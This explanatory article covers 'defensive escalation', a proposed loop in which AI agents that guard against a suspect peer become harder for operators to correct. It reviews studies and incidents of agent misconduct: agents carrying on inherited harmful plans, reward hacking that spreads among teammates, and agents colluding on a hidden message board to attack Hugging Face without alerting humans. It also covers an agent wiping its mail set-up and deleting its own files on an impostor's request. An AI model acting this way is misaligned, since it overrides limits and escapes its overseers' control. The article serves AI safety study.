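# Defensive escalation among AI agents and the loss of human control over the group

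## The proposed loop and the terms needed to follow it

Defensive escalation among AI agents is a proposed process by which people could lose control of AI systems that work in groups. It starts when one system behaves oddly and the systems around it protect themselves. Their protective measures make them harder for people to direct and make them look odd to other systems, which then protect themselves too. If this continues, operators may lose control of the whole group, even though each system reacted sensibly to the information it had. The idea dates from 2026 and rests on argument, as no known experiment or incident shows the full sequence in AI agents.

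Suppose eight surveillance drones patrol a valley. Each runs its own AI system, the drones exchange positions and sightings by radio, and one human operator directs them all. An adversary feeds false data to one drone, which drifts out of its sector and reports vehicles on a road that the others record as empty. Two neighbouring drones compare its messages with their own camera images, find a conflict and treat that drone as compromised. They discard its messages and start verifying every route change sent over the shared radio network before accepting it, because a compromised drone could forge one.

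The operator now orders one of these two neighbours to turn back. The order arrives over the same network, so the drone holds it for verification and flies on. The other five drones see that it has stopped sharing data and has not followed an order, so it looks to them much as the first drone did. Some of them raise their own defences against it, which completes one pass through the loop. Fewer drones now take orders promptly and more of them look suspect, although the adversary has interfered with only one.

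An *anomaly* here is behaviour that an observer doesn't expect from an agent, whether or not anything is wrong. The first alarm in the story was justified because that drone had bad data. The second was about a neighbour that was working as its designers intended. That was a *false alarm*, a judgement that a healthy agent is faulty or hostile. A single real fault can start the process, but it needs false alarms to continue.

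### Agents, orchestrators and peers

An AI *agent* is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans and acts through tools over many steps. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* contrasts agents with passive services such as chatbots, which only respond to what a user types. *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild*, an event at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser to book a trip. An agent runs as a loop in which a program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and repeats.

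In many groups of agents, a main agent, the *orchestrator*, breaks a job into parts, hands each part to a *subagent* and collects the results. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes this as one prompt loop launching others, which may launch more in turn, and thinks "prompt management strategy" is a better name for it than "swarm". *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which one lead agent and 999 helpers produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The lead had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead and to ask it when a task was unclear. Each agent ran in a sealed environment that connected to the outside only through a gateway, so the people in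 charge had one obvious place to cut the group off.

An agent's *peer* is another agent in the same group that has no standing authority over it. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a defined request and getting back a defined result. They have trouble interacting as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy between them.

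Products already put agents in that second position. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists several: a food-delivery tool through which several people's agents fill one group cart, a version of the Slack messaging service that brings different companies' coding agents into one team channel, and OpenAI's personal agents, which share a space with those of a user's teammates. In each case, the agents act for their own users. When the users also belong to different organisations, there may be nobody in charge of the whole group. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) warns that failures can then arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

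The two structures can overlap. The 999 helpers in the Fermat experiment answered to a lead but were peers to each other. None had authority over another, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. The important difference for the loop is who decides that an agent has become untrustworthy. A subagent can report its suspicion and leave the decision to the orchestrator or to the person above the orchestrator. In a group of peers, each agent may have to decide for itself, and its decision then becomes part of what the others observe.

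### Correction and corrigibility

A *correction* is an instruction from an authorised person to change course, stop or shut down. An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts corrections and doesn't work around them, even when they conflict with its current task. Corrigibility comes in degrees. Its opposite, *correction resistance*, is the degree to which a correction fails to change what an agent does. The drone that held its order for verification had only a little more correction resistance than before and was not rebelling, but even a small increase may be enough to matter in a fast-moving situation.

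A corrigible agent accepts correction from its operator, not from everyone. If it stopped whenever any message told it to, it would be useless to its owner and easy for an attacker to disable. It therefore has to distinguish real corrections from forged ones. But a check that blocks a hostile peer's forged order can also delay or block the operator's real one if both arrive by the same route and look alike.

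A *defensive response* is anything an agent does to protect itself or its task from a suspect peer, from mild steps such as ignoring messages to severe ones such as revoking the peer's access to shared systems. A *hardened* agent has raised its defences and accepts fewer messages or changes from outside. *Collective control* is people's ability to correct or stop the group as a whole. An operator who can't correct every agent may still have collective control, for instance by being able to shut down the network they all depend on. People can also lack collective control even when each agent passes a test of corrigibility on its own, because agents may behave differently once they have peers to defend against.

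### Cascade severance

Subramanyam Sahoo named the loop in *The Controllability Trap*, a March 2026 paper listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The paper proposes a scheme for keeping military AI agents under human control, starting from six "governance failures", each tied to a capability that earlier automated systems lacked. Five can occur with a single agent. It may interpret an instruction differently from the way the operator meant it. It may absorb a correction into its planning so that its behaviour hardly changes. It may hold to its own picture of the world when the operator's differs. It may use its tools to take a series of small steps that together commit the operator to something irreversible. Over a long mission, the operator's understanding of the agent's state may diverge from its actual state.

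The sixth failure Sahoo describes, *cascade severance*, comes from coordination between agents. Agents that detect anomalous behaviour in a peer raise their defences, which makes them harder to correct and anomalous themselves, so more agents react and the operator loses control of the group. The paper's later discussion of remedies attributes the failure to "positive feedback loops" that start when an agent raises its defences without asking the operator. The paper calls an agent *severed* if it no longer responds to its operator's instructions or responds to them incorrectly.

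Spelled out, the claim has five premises:

1. Peers notice an anomaly in one agent.
2. They respond defensively.
3. Their defences raise their correction resistance.
4. Hardened agents look anomalous to other peers, so the process repeats and grows.
5. The result is loss of control over the group, and not merely over one agent.

The claim needs all five premises, and it would fail differently depending on which one was false. Without the third, the agents could come to distrust one another and still obey their operator. They would work badly together, but a person could stop them. The third premise is also less obvious than the first two, because a defence against a peer need not affect the operator's channel. A drone that ignores its neighbour's sightings is as easy to recall as before, but it becomes harder to recall if it begins to verify every route change.

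The fourth premise is that other agents can see raised defences, and that these look to them like a fault or an attack. It also requires each hardened agent to cause, on average, more than one further agent to harden, because otherwise the process will usually die out after a few steps. A *defensive cascade* is the loop described in the first four premises, whatever its consequences. It becomes cascade severance only if the fifth premise also holds. An operator who has lost three of eight drones, for example, may still have enough control over the other five to end the mission safely.

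Sahoo adds that an enemy could set off the loop on purpose. In one attack the paper describes, "cascade induction", the attacker fakes anomalous behaviour within a swarm so that the swarm isolates agents that are working properly. The attacker does not need to take over any drones, because making one look anomalous to the others is enough to make the swarm's own safety measures break up the formation.

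### What the paper offers in support

Sahoo reports no experiment on the loop, but the paper asks the agencies that buy such systems to run one before deployment by deliberately compromising part of a swarm and seeing whether the problem spreads. It also lists behaviour in large formations and interactions between failures among its open limitations. Both bear directly on a cascade, which depends on the number of agents and on how one agent's problem spreads to the next.

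The paper cites only one work for cascade severance, *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). AutoGen is an open-source framework for building applications from several agents that converse with one another, and the main text of the 2023 paper is about cooperation. In one example, a Commander agent receives a user's question, has a Writer agent write code to answer it, and passes the code to a Safeguard agent that checks whether it is safe to run. The test used 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, and measured detection of unsafe code with a score that reflects both missed dangers and false alarms. Separating the checking from the writing improved that score by 8% with the language model GPT-4 and by 35% with the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

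That is modest support for the first premise, since it shows one agent noticing a fault in another's work. It doesn't support the second, because the Writer isn't excluded or ignored when the Safeguard raises a flag. The Commander sends the problem back to the Writer with debugging information, and the Writer tries again. The framework also has a group chat in which agents share the same context and talk in no fixed order. This is closer to a group of peers, although a manager component chooses each speaker and broadcasts the reply.

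In the AutoGen experiments, two agents working through simulated household tasks sometimes got stuck repeating the same error. A third agent helped end these loops by supplying a piece of common sense at the first signs of trouble, such as the rule that one must pick up an object before examining it, and performance rose by 15% on average. On the dangers of larger groups, Wu and colleagues wrote only that more agents "may also introduce new safety challenges". The paper therefore shows that language-model agents can work in groups and check one another, but it gives no evidence that they defend themselves against each other or that such defences spread.

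The paper's worked scenario does not fill the gap. It follows eight surveillance drones to illustrate how the proposed controls would operate. Among other quantities, it tracks the share of drones that respond correctly to the operator's latest test instruction and still behave in line with their last confirmed orders. This share is 1.0 at every step for which Sahoo reports it, and a single severed drone would have lowered it to 0.875. All eight drones were therefore still under control at those steps, and the scenario never sets off the loop. If it had, the figures would still have been Sahoo's own choices and not measurements, but a full run would have shown what sort of defence was meant, how it blocked a correction and what the other drones detected.

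In *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (Bloomberg, November 2025), the journalist Gideon Lichfield imagined a more dramatic case of agents misreading one another, the "Great Agentic Cascade of July 2028". In this fictional scenario, a minor bug disables a company that manages traffic for many large internet services. The services' agents respond by starting up servers at other cloud firms, whose agents take the flood of requests for a possible cyberattack, lock out new customers and slow down existing ones. Companies switch to servers on their own premises, electricity demand jumps, and the power utilities' agents impose rolling blackouts. Self-driving cars pull over and block ambulances, and retail investors' trading agents disrupt the markets.

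Lichfield says the events are invented, so the story is not evidence, but it is useful for comparison. The first two premises appear clearly in it. The cloud firms' agents notice something unusual and defend against it, and the unusual thing is another agent's emergency measure. The story then departs from the proposed loop. The lockouts spread trouble by pushing demand onto other parties' servers and power lines, and no agent becomes suspicious of the cloud firms for raising their defences. No agent refuses a correction, either. People shut the markets temporarily, and IT teams restore some order with great effort.

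## How the loop differs from contagion, conformity and collusion

Lichfield's story shows how trouble could pass through many AI systems without any of them growing suspicious of a peer's defences. Real agents have similarly copied one another, given way to majorities and worked together on things nobody had approved. These processes and a defensive cascade call for different remedies, and evidence for one of these processes is not evidence for the loop. They are easy to confuse with a cascade because in each of them many agents depart from their expected behaviour within a short time.

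*Contagion* is the spread of a behaviour among agents that copy or adopt it from one another. *Conformity* is an agent's tendency to take the position most of its peers hold, even if it would choose differently alone. Conformity can cause contagion, but a single peer's example may also be enough. *Collusion* is cooperation between agents without authorisation from the people in charge. Contagion doesn't require cooperation, since an agent can copy a peer that is unaware of it.

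Three questions help distinguish a defensive cascade from contagion, conformity and collusion. Does the second agent copy the first or oppose it? Does its response make it look anomalous to other peers? Does the second agent become harder for an authorised person to correct?

| Process | What the second agent does | How it then looks to peers | Effect on correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Copies the first | Like the agents it copied | Depends on what it copied |
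| Conformity | Joins the majority | Less unusual than before | The majority may pull a corrected agent back |
| Collusion | Helps the first | Like a partner to those involved, perhaps odd to others | Harder if the agents hide what they do |
| Defensive cascade | Shuts out or opposes the first | Faulty or hostile | Harder, because the defence also blocks corrections |

The easiest difference to observe is usually whether the second agent copies the first or opposes it. Under contagion, a second drone would leave its own sector too, while a defensive drone stays on course and discards the first drone's messages. Contagion continues as long as agents find the new behaviour acceptable, whereas a defensive cascade continues as long as they find it alarming. Making agents more suspicious of their peers should therefore slow contagion, but it could speed up a defensive cascade.

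Correction resistance separates the processes less cleanly, because agents that copy or collude may also ignore their operator.

Many agents may also change at once because something outside the group affects them all. If a jammer disturbs all eight drones and each begins to verify its orders, there is no loop, because each would have done so alone. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, proposes a comparison that would show this. Researchers remove the link between the agents and check whether the effect persists, shrinks or disappears. For the drones, that would mean hiding each one's behaviour from the others while the jammer stays on.

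### Taking over another agent's unsafe plan

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, gives the most detailed account of contagion. It compares a group of agents to a population in an epidemic. An outbreak begins with an accidental "mutation", in which an agent on a legitimate task comes up with a prohibited shortcut by itself. Contagion follows if a message or shared file carries the plan to another agent and that agent acts on it. An affected agent recovers when it drops the plan, or when someone isolates or resets the agent. The plan spreads through the text that the agents read, so the underlying models stay the same.

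In the simplest version of the model, each affected agent passes its plan to *d* others before it recovers, and each recipient adopts the plan with probability *q*. The reproduction number is then *d* × *q*. If an agent reaches four peers and 30% of them adopt the plan, it affects 1.2 further agents on average, and the outbreak can grow. The group can be in danger even if agents very rarely invent bad plans, because *q* measures how readily they follow one. The same arithmetic could describe a defensive cascade, with *q* as the probability that a peer becomes alarmed and more defensive.

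To measure adoption, the Tencent team built RogueHandoff-20, which consists of 20 simulated jobs in areas such as incident response, refunds, medical communication and the shutdown of a model. In each job an agent can inspect the situation, take one harmful action or finish the work safely. The team ran every job three ways, giving the agent a legitimate task, a direct request to do the harmful thing, or another agent's half-finished work towards the harmful goal. For the half-finished work, a version of Qwen with weakened refusals started the job and issued the harmful command. The team froze the record before the command ran, presented it to the tested agent as the preceding work, and added only the instruction "Continue". The team counted harm only if a protected log showed that the tested agent then carried out the action itself.

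Across the four main model set-ups, agents did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of inherited ones. They also did harm more often when they inherited the work than when a user asked for it directly. The rate rose from 40% for direct requests to 85% for inherited work in one DeepSeek model, from 20% to 55% in GLM-5.3, and only from 90% to 95% in the Qwen model. A model's refusal of harmful user requests is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat a colleague's unfinished work.

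The harmful command itself seems to have mattered more than the reasoning before it. When Wu and colleagues cut the inherited record short, the DeepSeek model did no harm, but it also never completed the job safely. All of its runs timed out or ended unresolved. A smaller GLM model did harm in 6 of the 22 runs where the shortened record ended on a complete command, and in none of the 38 where it ended in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text.

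These agents copied a predecessor by continuing what it had begun, rather than opposing it. But the experiment covered a single handoff, with no third agent to notice anything or pass the plan on, and the authors state that their results do not "demonstrate an autonomous cascade". The low figure for normal tasks is also imprecise, since no failures in 20 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

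The team separately tested whether agents working on unrelated tasks could reach one another. Under the default settings of one widely available tool for running coding agents, text passed between two environments that were meant to be separate. Contagion could spread this way, but the researchers supplied the address, so no agent had to discover it.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Copying over several steps does appear in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a Harvard Business School study of 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop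 and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

Only 7% of the agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Among those who saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced further cheating but did not prevent it. An AI reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat.

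Vaid then planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest. But none of the agents cheated on the second problem. Some of the cheating may also not have been copied. In a separate experiment, some agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, even though they had seen no cheating.

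It isn't certain whether agents copy because they take the record as permission or simply because it shows them a method that passes. Several results favour permission, including a large effect from the labels alone, but the high rate of copying after a rejection suggests that the method matters too. The agent doesn't treat its teammate as a threat in either case. A cheating agent also comes to resemble the teammates it copied, so its conduct gives other cheaters no cause for alarm.

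Contagion may still weaken human control. The cheating agents were breaking a rule in their own instructions, and copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a line in the record noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The line was in a shared file and included no order to stop, so it was not quite a correction, but the result suggests that a late reversal may leave most of the copied behaviour in place.

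Warnings were the closest thing to a defensive response in these experiments. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about an unlabeled cheat, the number of cheaters fell from 54 of 84 to 18. Warnings had much less effect once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, and 82% of agents still cheated. Opposition between peers can therefore be useful and need not lead to a cascade. The agents that gave warnings did not cut anyone off, and the study did not measure whether teammates became suspicious of them.

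An agent may also neither copy nor oppose its peer. When Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 could see that a teammate had exploited a faulty test and that the cheat had been accepted, it reported the test in all 84 cases and took no measures against the teammate.

### Conformity and what counts as normal

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied more directly how a majority influences an agent's opinion. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions, with groups of agents choosing between the two opinions in each pair. At each step, they picked one agent at random, told it which opinion each of the others supported and asked for its own. Agents kept no memory of earlier steps.

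One formula fitted nearly all the results. Let *m* be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone supports B to +1 if everyone supports A. The probability that an agent chooses A is

P(*m*) = ½ {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

Here *h* is the model's own bias towards A, β is the strength of its pull towards the majority, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With illustrative values of β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent chooses A about 69% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only about 8% of the time when 90% of the group supports B. A group that starts with that majority will tend to keep it, even though every member has its own bias towards A.

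De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, meaning that a group holds the opposite of the view it would reach if it started evenly split. For Google's model Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where such a state can last. On a question about gender and biological sex, the researchers added 35 agents that always gave the same answer to a group of 50 ordinary agents. The majority switched to that answer and kept it after the researchers removed the 35. On renewable energy, the group returned to its original view even after the researchers had added 225 such agents. Whether a temporary push has lasting effects therefore depends on the model and the question.

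These agents expressed opinions and had no operator to obey or tools to misuse, so the study provides little direct evidence about loss of control. It does show that conformity has one effect opposite to that of the proposed loop, since joining the majority makes an agent less unusual, whereas hardening is supposed to make it more unusual.

Conformity and the loop could still interact, because agents may judge what is anomalous by what the rest of the group does. When only two of eight drones verify every order, those two stand out. Once alarm has led six to do so, verification may look normal and the two drones that obey at once may look suspect. Conformity could then lead those two to verify every order as well. New alarms might become rarer, but the operator would be no better off, because the whole group would now be slower to obey.

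### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented collective failure of AI agents so far took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to agents' messages and reasoning. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focuses on 7 to 13 July.

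OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of computer security tasks, intending each to work in isolation. An estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's targets were impossible to break into in the required way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal system they all used. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, assigned tasks and reserved shared resources. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how the benchmark scored its tasks.

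This was collusion, since agents that were meant to work separately cooperated without permission. It also looks like contagion, because more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing partly with the words "peers doing it".

Imitation is only part of the explanation. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives. Anderson adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure therefore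 describes a largely self-selected group, and an ordinary agent shown the same messages might have joined less readily.

Agents may simply have reinvented the board after OpenAI cleared it. Agents had used an earlier board in June. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the internal system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and on 8 July agents in newly launched runs began again. The new agents could not have read the erased messages there, but they were running on similar models, faced the same kind of obstacle and had access to the same kind of shared system. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create such boards since at least May. A common cause like this can bring a problem back after someone has removed every trace of the first outbreak.

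According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security alert on 27 June led OpenAI staff to agents using an improvised message board, and the staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. So people had seen at least part of the problem before the July attack and underestimated it, although Anderson wrote that OpenAI had cleared the first board without detecting it.

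There is very little sign of agents defending themselves or their operators against the others. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and others took their concerns to the board instead. One agent judged the attack malicious and so refused to join it. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data, and the agent that proposed it complied. But neither tried to stop the whole attack.

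The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the records. One was a model that had also taken part in the incident, and they warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. The investigators may have missed some cases of resistance, but they are much less likely to have missed a large defensive movement, since most of the agents active on the board were openly working on the attack. This failure grew because other agents joined in, and it might have been smaller if more of them had treated the first attackers as a threat.

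### When one event contains both processes

Agents that cooperate against their instructions can still come to distrust one another, and the message board has small examples of this. One agent had asked others to leave a shared file alone, then found that someone had changed it. The agent suspected a reckless or malicious peer and planned to restore its own version. On 13 July another agent accidentally posted under a peer's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, so readers could check that later messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day at least 19 agents had posted keys, and the board held 429 signed messages.

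Signing was a defence against peers, but it apparently spread by contagion rather than through a defensive cascade. At least one agent adopted it after seeing another do so and thought it would make coordination more trustworthy. Wijk and colleagues describe no case in which signing made an agent look hostile to others. A group might therefore harden quickly because its members copy a sensible precaution, even if none of them mistakes another for a threat.

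Such a precaution could still make the group harder to correct. If agents acted only on signed messages from peers they knew, they might ignore an unsigned order to stop that a person posted on the same board. This is an inference from how the signatures worked. The investigation reports no such refusal, and at least one agent seemed to trust a signature without checking it.

Contagion could also set off the loop by supplying its first anomaly. If cheating spreads through part of a team, the honest agents may cut the cheaters off. The cheaters may then retaliate or raise defences against peers that reject their work and no longer answer them. Vaid mentions a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported cheating to their group but had no tools to stop it. The power to exclude a peer might have let them contain the cheating, but it would also have let them start a defensive cascade.

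The reverse order is also possible. Agents that shut out a suspect peer may form an alliance against it and coordinate without their operators' permission. Anderson sees a related danger in training agents to resist exploitation by others, because it may tie them more firmly to their current goals and make them less corrigible. He also cites an example of conflict without collusion, an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents with incompatible goals sabotaged each other.

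In a mixed event, investigators could not use the total number of agents that changed to tell which process was at work. They would need to know what each agent had read just before it changed and whether it then followed a peer, shut one out or adopted a precaution that had become customary. Such records can exist, since the Hugging Face investigation could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them and often to those that read them.

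## How agents in current frameworks judge and exclude a peer

The signatures on the Hugging Face attackers' message board let an agent confirm who had written a message, but not whether the writer was working properly. The loop's first premise, that peers notice an anomaly, depends on this harder judgement, for which agents have little evidence. An agent can't inspect a peer's model and usually can't read its reasoning. It sees the messages, files and results the peer produces, and whatever the system has told it about the peer's job.

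### How a suspicion forms and where it stays

In AutoGen, one agent's message is added to the text that the next agent's model reads. An agent's role gives it a standard for judging the message, as the Safeguard's role did when the Safeguard checked the Writer's code. An agent without such a role can judge the message only by the task and the earlier conversation.

Newer frameworks add memory that persists between conversations. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents using one of these, OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine and access to a shared Discord chat server. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

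In a system like this, suspicion could begin with a peer's message that arrives by chat or email and that OpenClaw adds to the model's prompt. The model compares the message with its instructions and the earlier conversation. If something seems wrong, the agent can write a note in one of its own files. A warning written in its operating instructions will keep influencing it, because they go into the prompt at every turn, but it may have to search for a note in an old daily log. The agent can also post its suspicion in a shared channel, where its peers will read it.

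An agent can easily lose a suspicion that exists only in one conversation. One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused to deal with the researcher any further. The researcher then took the display name of Ash's owner. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account number was still the researcher's. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the exchange, accepted the impostor as its owner and deleted its own memory and instruction files on request.

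Written suspicions last longer, but someone else may have planted them. Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The researcher, who could still edit the document, added a table of banned members with a reason for each ban. When asked to enforce it, Ash removed the people listed, including members of the research team. Another planted entry led Ash to email an agent called Flux to try to make it shut down. Ash also sent the link to a third agent without being asked, so the false rules could have spread further.

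### Warnings and overreactions among live agents

The clearest warning in the study came from an agent called Doug to another called Mira. A researcher had asked each of them separately to move a file. Doug had refused, but Mira had complied. When their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's and warned that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them, starting with legitimate research questions and then making requests about their file systems. Mira asked their owner for guidance and said it would refuse such requests in future.

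Doug gave this warning without being told to, unlike the "vaccinated" agents that researchers have prepared to warn their peers, and the warning was accurate. But the suspect was a human and neither agent lost access to anything, so the case shows that one agent can pass a suspicion to another, not that agents exclude one another.

Doug and Mira also showed how agreement can mislead. A researcher emailed them both, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They rightly rejected the email. But they confirmed their judgement by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen, and Mira called their agreement "good redundancy". If the email had been true, both would have made the same mistake. A second agent's suspicion therefore adds little when both agents rely on the same evidence.

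In the study's closest example of one agent judging another, an agent outside the laboratory put the agent Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Ash had overreacted to a request from a researcher, who gave it a fictional password in confidence and then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so after the researcher had approved the step twice, it wiped its whole local mail set-up, which its owner then had to reinstall. The email survived on the provider's server. Ash described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and was on the list within about a day.

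Ash really had done something strange and destructive, but the accusation was wrong because the researcher had willingly shared the password and asked for the deletion. Shapira and colleagues don't report that anyone acted on the list, and the post containing it has since disappeared.

Whether suspicion leads to exclusion also depends on an agent's tools. In another case, a researcher who was upset at being named in a public post pressed Ash for one concession after another. Ash agreed to leave the server and announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but then replied to the next person who wrote because it had no way to mute anyone. An agent that could revoke a peer's access might have actually excluded that peer after a similar overreaction.

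These cases show what can happen but not how often it happens. In a later version of the study, Shapira and colleagues add that they had not followed OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's channels.

### Why most flagged agents may be healthy

Even a good detector will accuse many healthy agents if faults are rare. Suppose that 1% of agents are faulty, that a check catches 95% of those, and that it also flags 5% of healthy agents. Among 10,000 agents, 100 are faulty and the check flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. The probability that a flagged agent is faulty is therefore

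P(faulty | flagged) = 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16.

About five out of six flagged agents are healthy. Catching every faulty agent would raise the faulty share of flagged agents to only 17%, whereas reducing false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 66%. The false-alarm rate therefore matters more than the detection rate for a defensive cascade, and it is the number that studies of peer defence most often omit.

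A second check with the same error rates would raise the probability from 16% to about 78% if its errors were independent of the first one's. If a second agent only reads the first agent's accusation and agrees, the probability stays at 16%, although the group may become more confident.

Peers also make many judgements. If eight healthy drones each check the other seven, they make 56 in a round. With independent errors and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in that round is 94%. Real errors would be correlated, which lowers this figure, but a large group that watches itself closely should expect some false alarms all the time, so what matters is how it responds to them.

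A rule that is far too harsh on an ordinary day could be reasonable during an attack. If an attacker has compromised a fifth of the group, the same flag means an 83% chance that the flagged agent is faulty.

### Trust weights from past accuracy

The mildest form of defence is to keep listening to a doubtful peer but give its messages less weight. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied this with a model that sociologists developed for human groups. Agent *i* starts with an opinion *s*ᵢ, and in each round its current opinion *b*ᵢ changes according to

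*b*ᵢ(*t*+1) = γ*s*ᵢ + (1 − γ)[α*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − α) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)].

Here γ is the agent's attachment to its starting opinion, α is its reluctance to change its current one, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to peer *j*. The formula explained 85–98% of the variation in opinions in ten-round discussions among language models.

It also shows how much influence a single stubborn attacker can have. In one example, six agents all talk to one another, and each healthy agent's final opinion comes 70% from its peers and 30% from its own starting view. The attacker determines more than half of the group's final opinion if the others give it over 29% of their attention. An equal share would be 20%, so the attacker only has to be somewhat more persuasive than average.

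The defence reduces that share. Before the main task, every agent answers ten questions whose answers the system's owner knows, and the owner squares each agent's accuracy to get its weight. An agent with 80% accuracy gets a weight of 0.64, and one with 50% gets 0.25. Whenever peers read an agent's messages, they see its weight beside its name and an instruction to favour highly trusted speakers, so they act on the owner's judgement of that agent.

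This works against a simple attacker. Abedini and colleagues measured how often healthy agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. The rate fell from 49% to 21% in the most vulnerable of five models, and to 5% or less in the other four. But the fixed weights backfired when the attacker answered the ten questions honestly and began lying afterwards. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, attacks then succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 9% without any trust system. Updating the weights on a random fifth of later questions reduced the success rate to 15%. But in three of the five models, an attacker that had first earned trust still did better than an ordinary attacker facing no defence.

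The main text doesn't report how often a healthy agent received a low weight, but a ten-question test is noisy. An agent whose true accuracy is 80% will get six or fewer right about 12% of the time by chance. It will then start with a weight of 0.36 or less, and will keep that weight if the weights are fixed. This false alarm is mild, since peers still hear the agent and it can regain its standing if the weights are updated later.

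### Trust scores that can cut a peer off

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harsher system that targets sleeper agents, which behave well until a particular trigger makes them harmful. A small language model screens each instruction that one agent sends another and lets clearly harmless ones through. The rest go to a jury of other agents with relevant roles and good trust scores. Each juror votes on whether to block the instruction, and the system weights each vote by the juror's trust score and stated confidence.

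The verdict then changes the trust score of the agent under review, which is

*T* = α / (α + β),

where α counts safe exchanges and β counts unsafe ones, with a heavy penalty for each unsafe one. (This α is unrelated to the one in the opinion model.) Suppose an agent has ten safe exchanges behind it and each unsafe one counts ten times as much, a penalty chosen here for illustration. One unsafe verdict lowers its trust from 1.0 to 0.5, a second to 0.33 and a third to 0.25. After just one such verdict it would need another 80 safe exchanges to climb back to 0.9.

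If the score drops below 0.3, the system cuts all the agent's links and replaces it with a copy that has the same role but none of its memory. No person has to approve this. The copy starts with a clean record, so old suspicions about the original would not carry over. The copy could also lack any operator instructions that were stored only in the original's memory.

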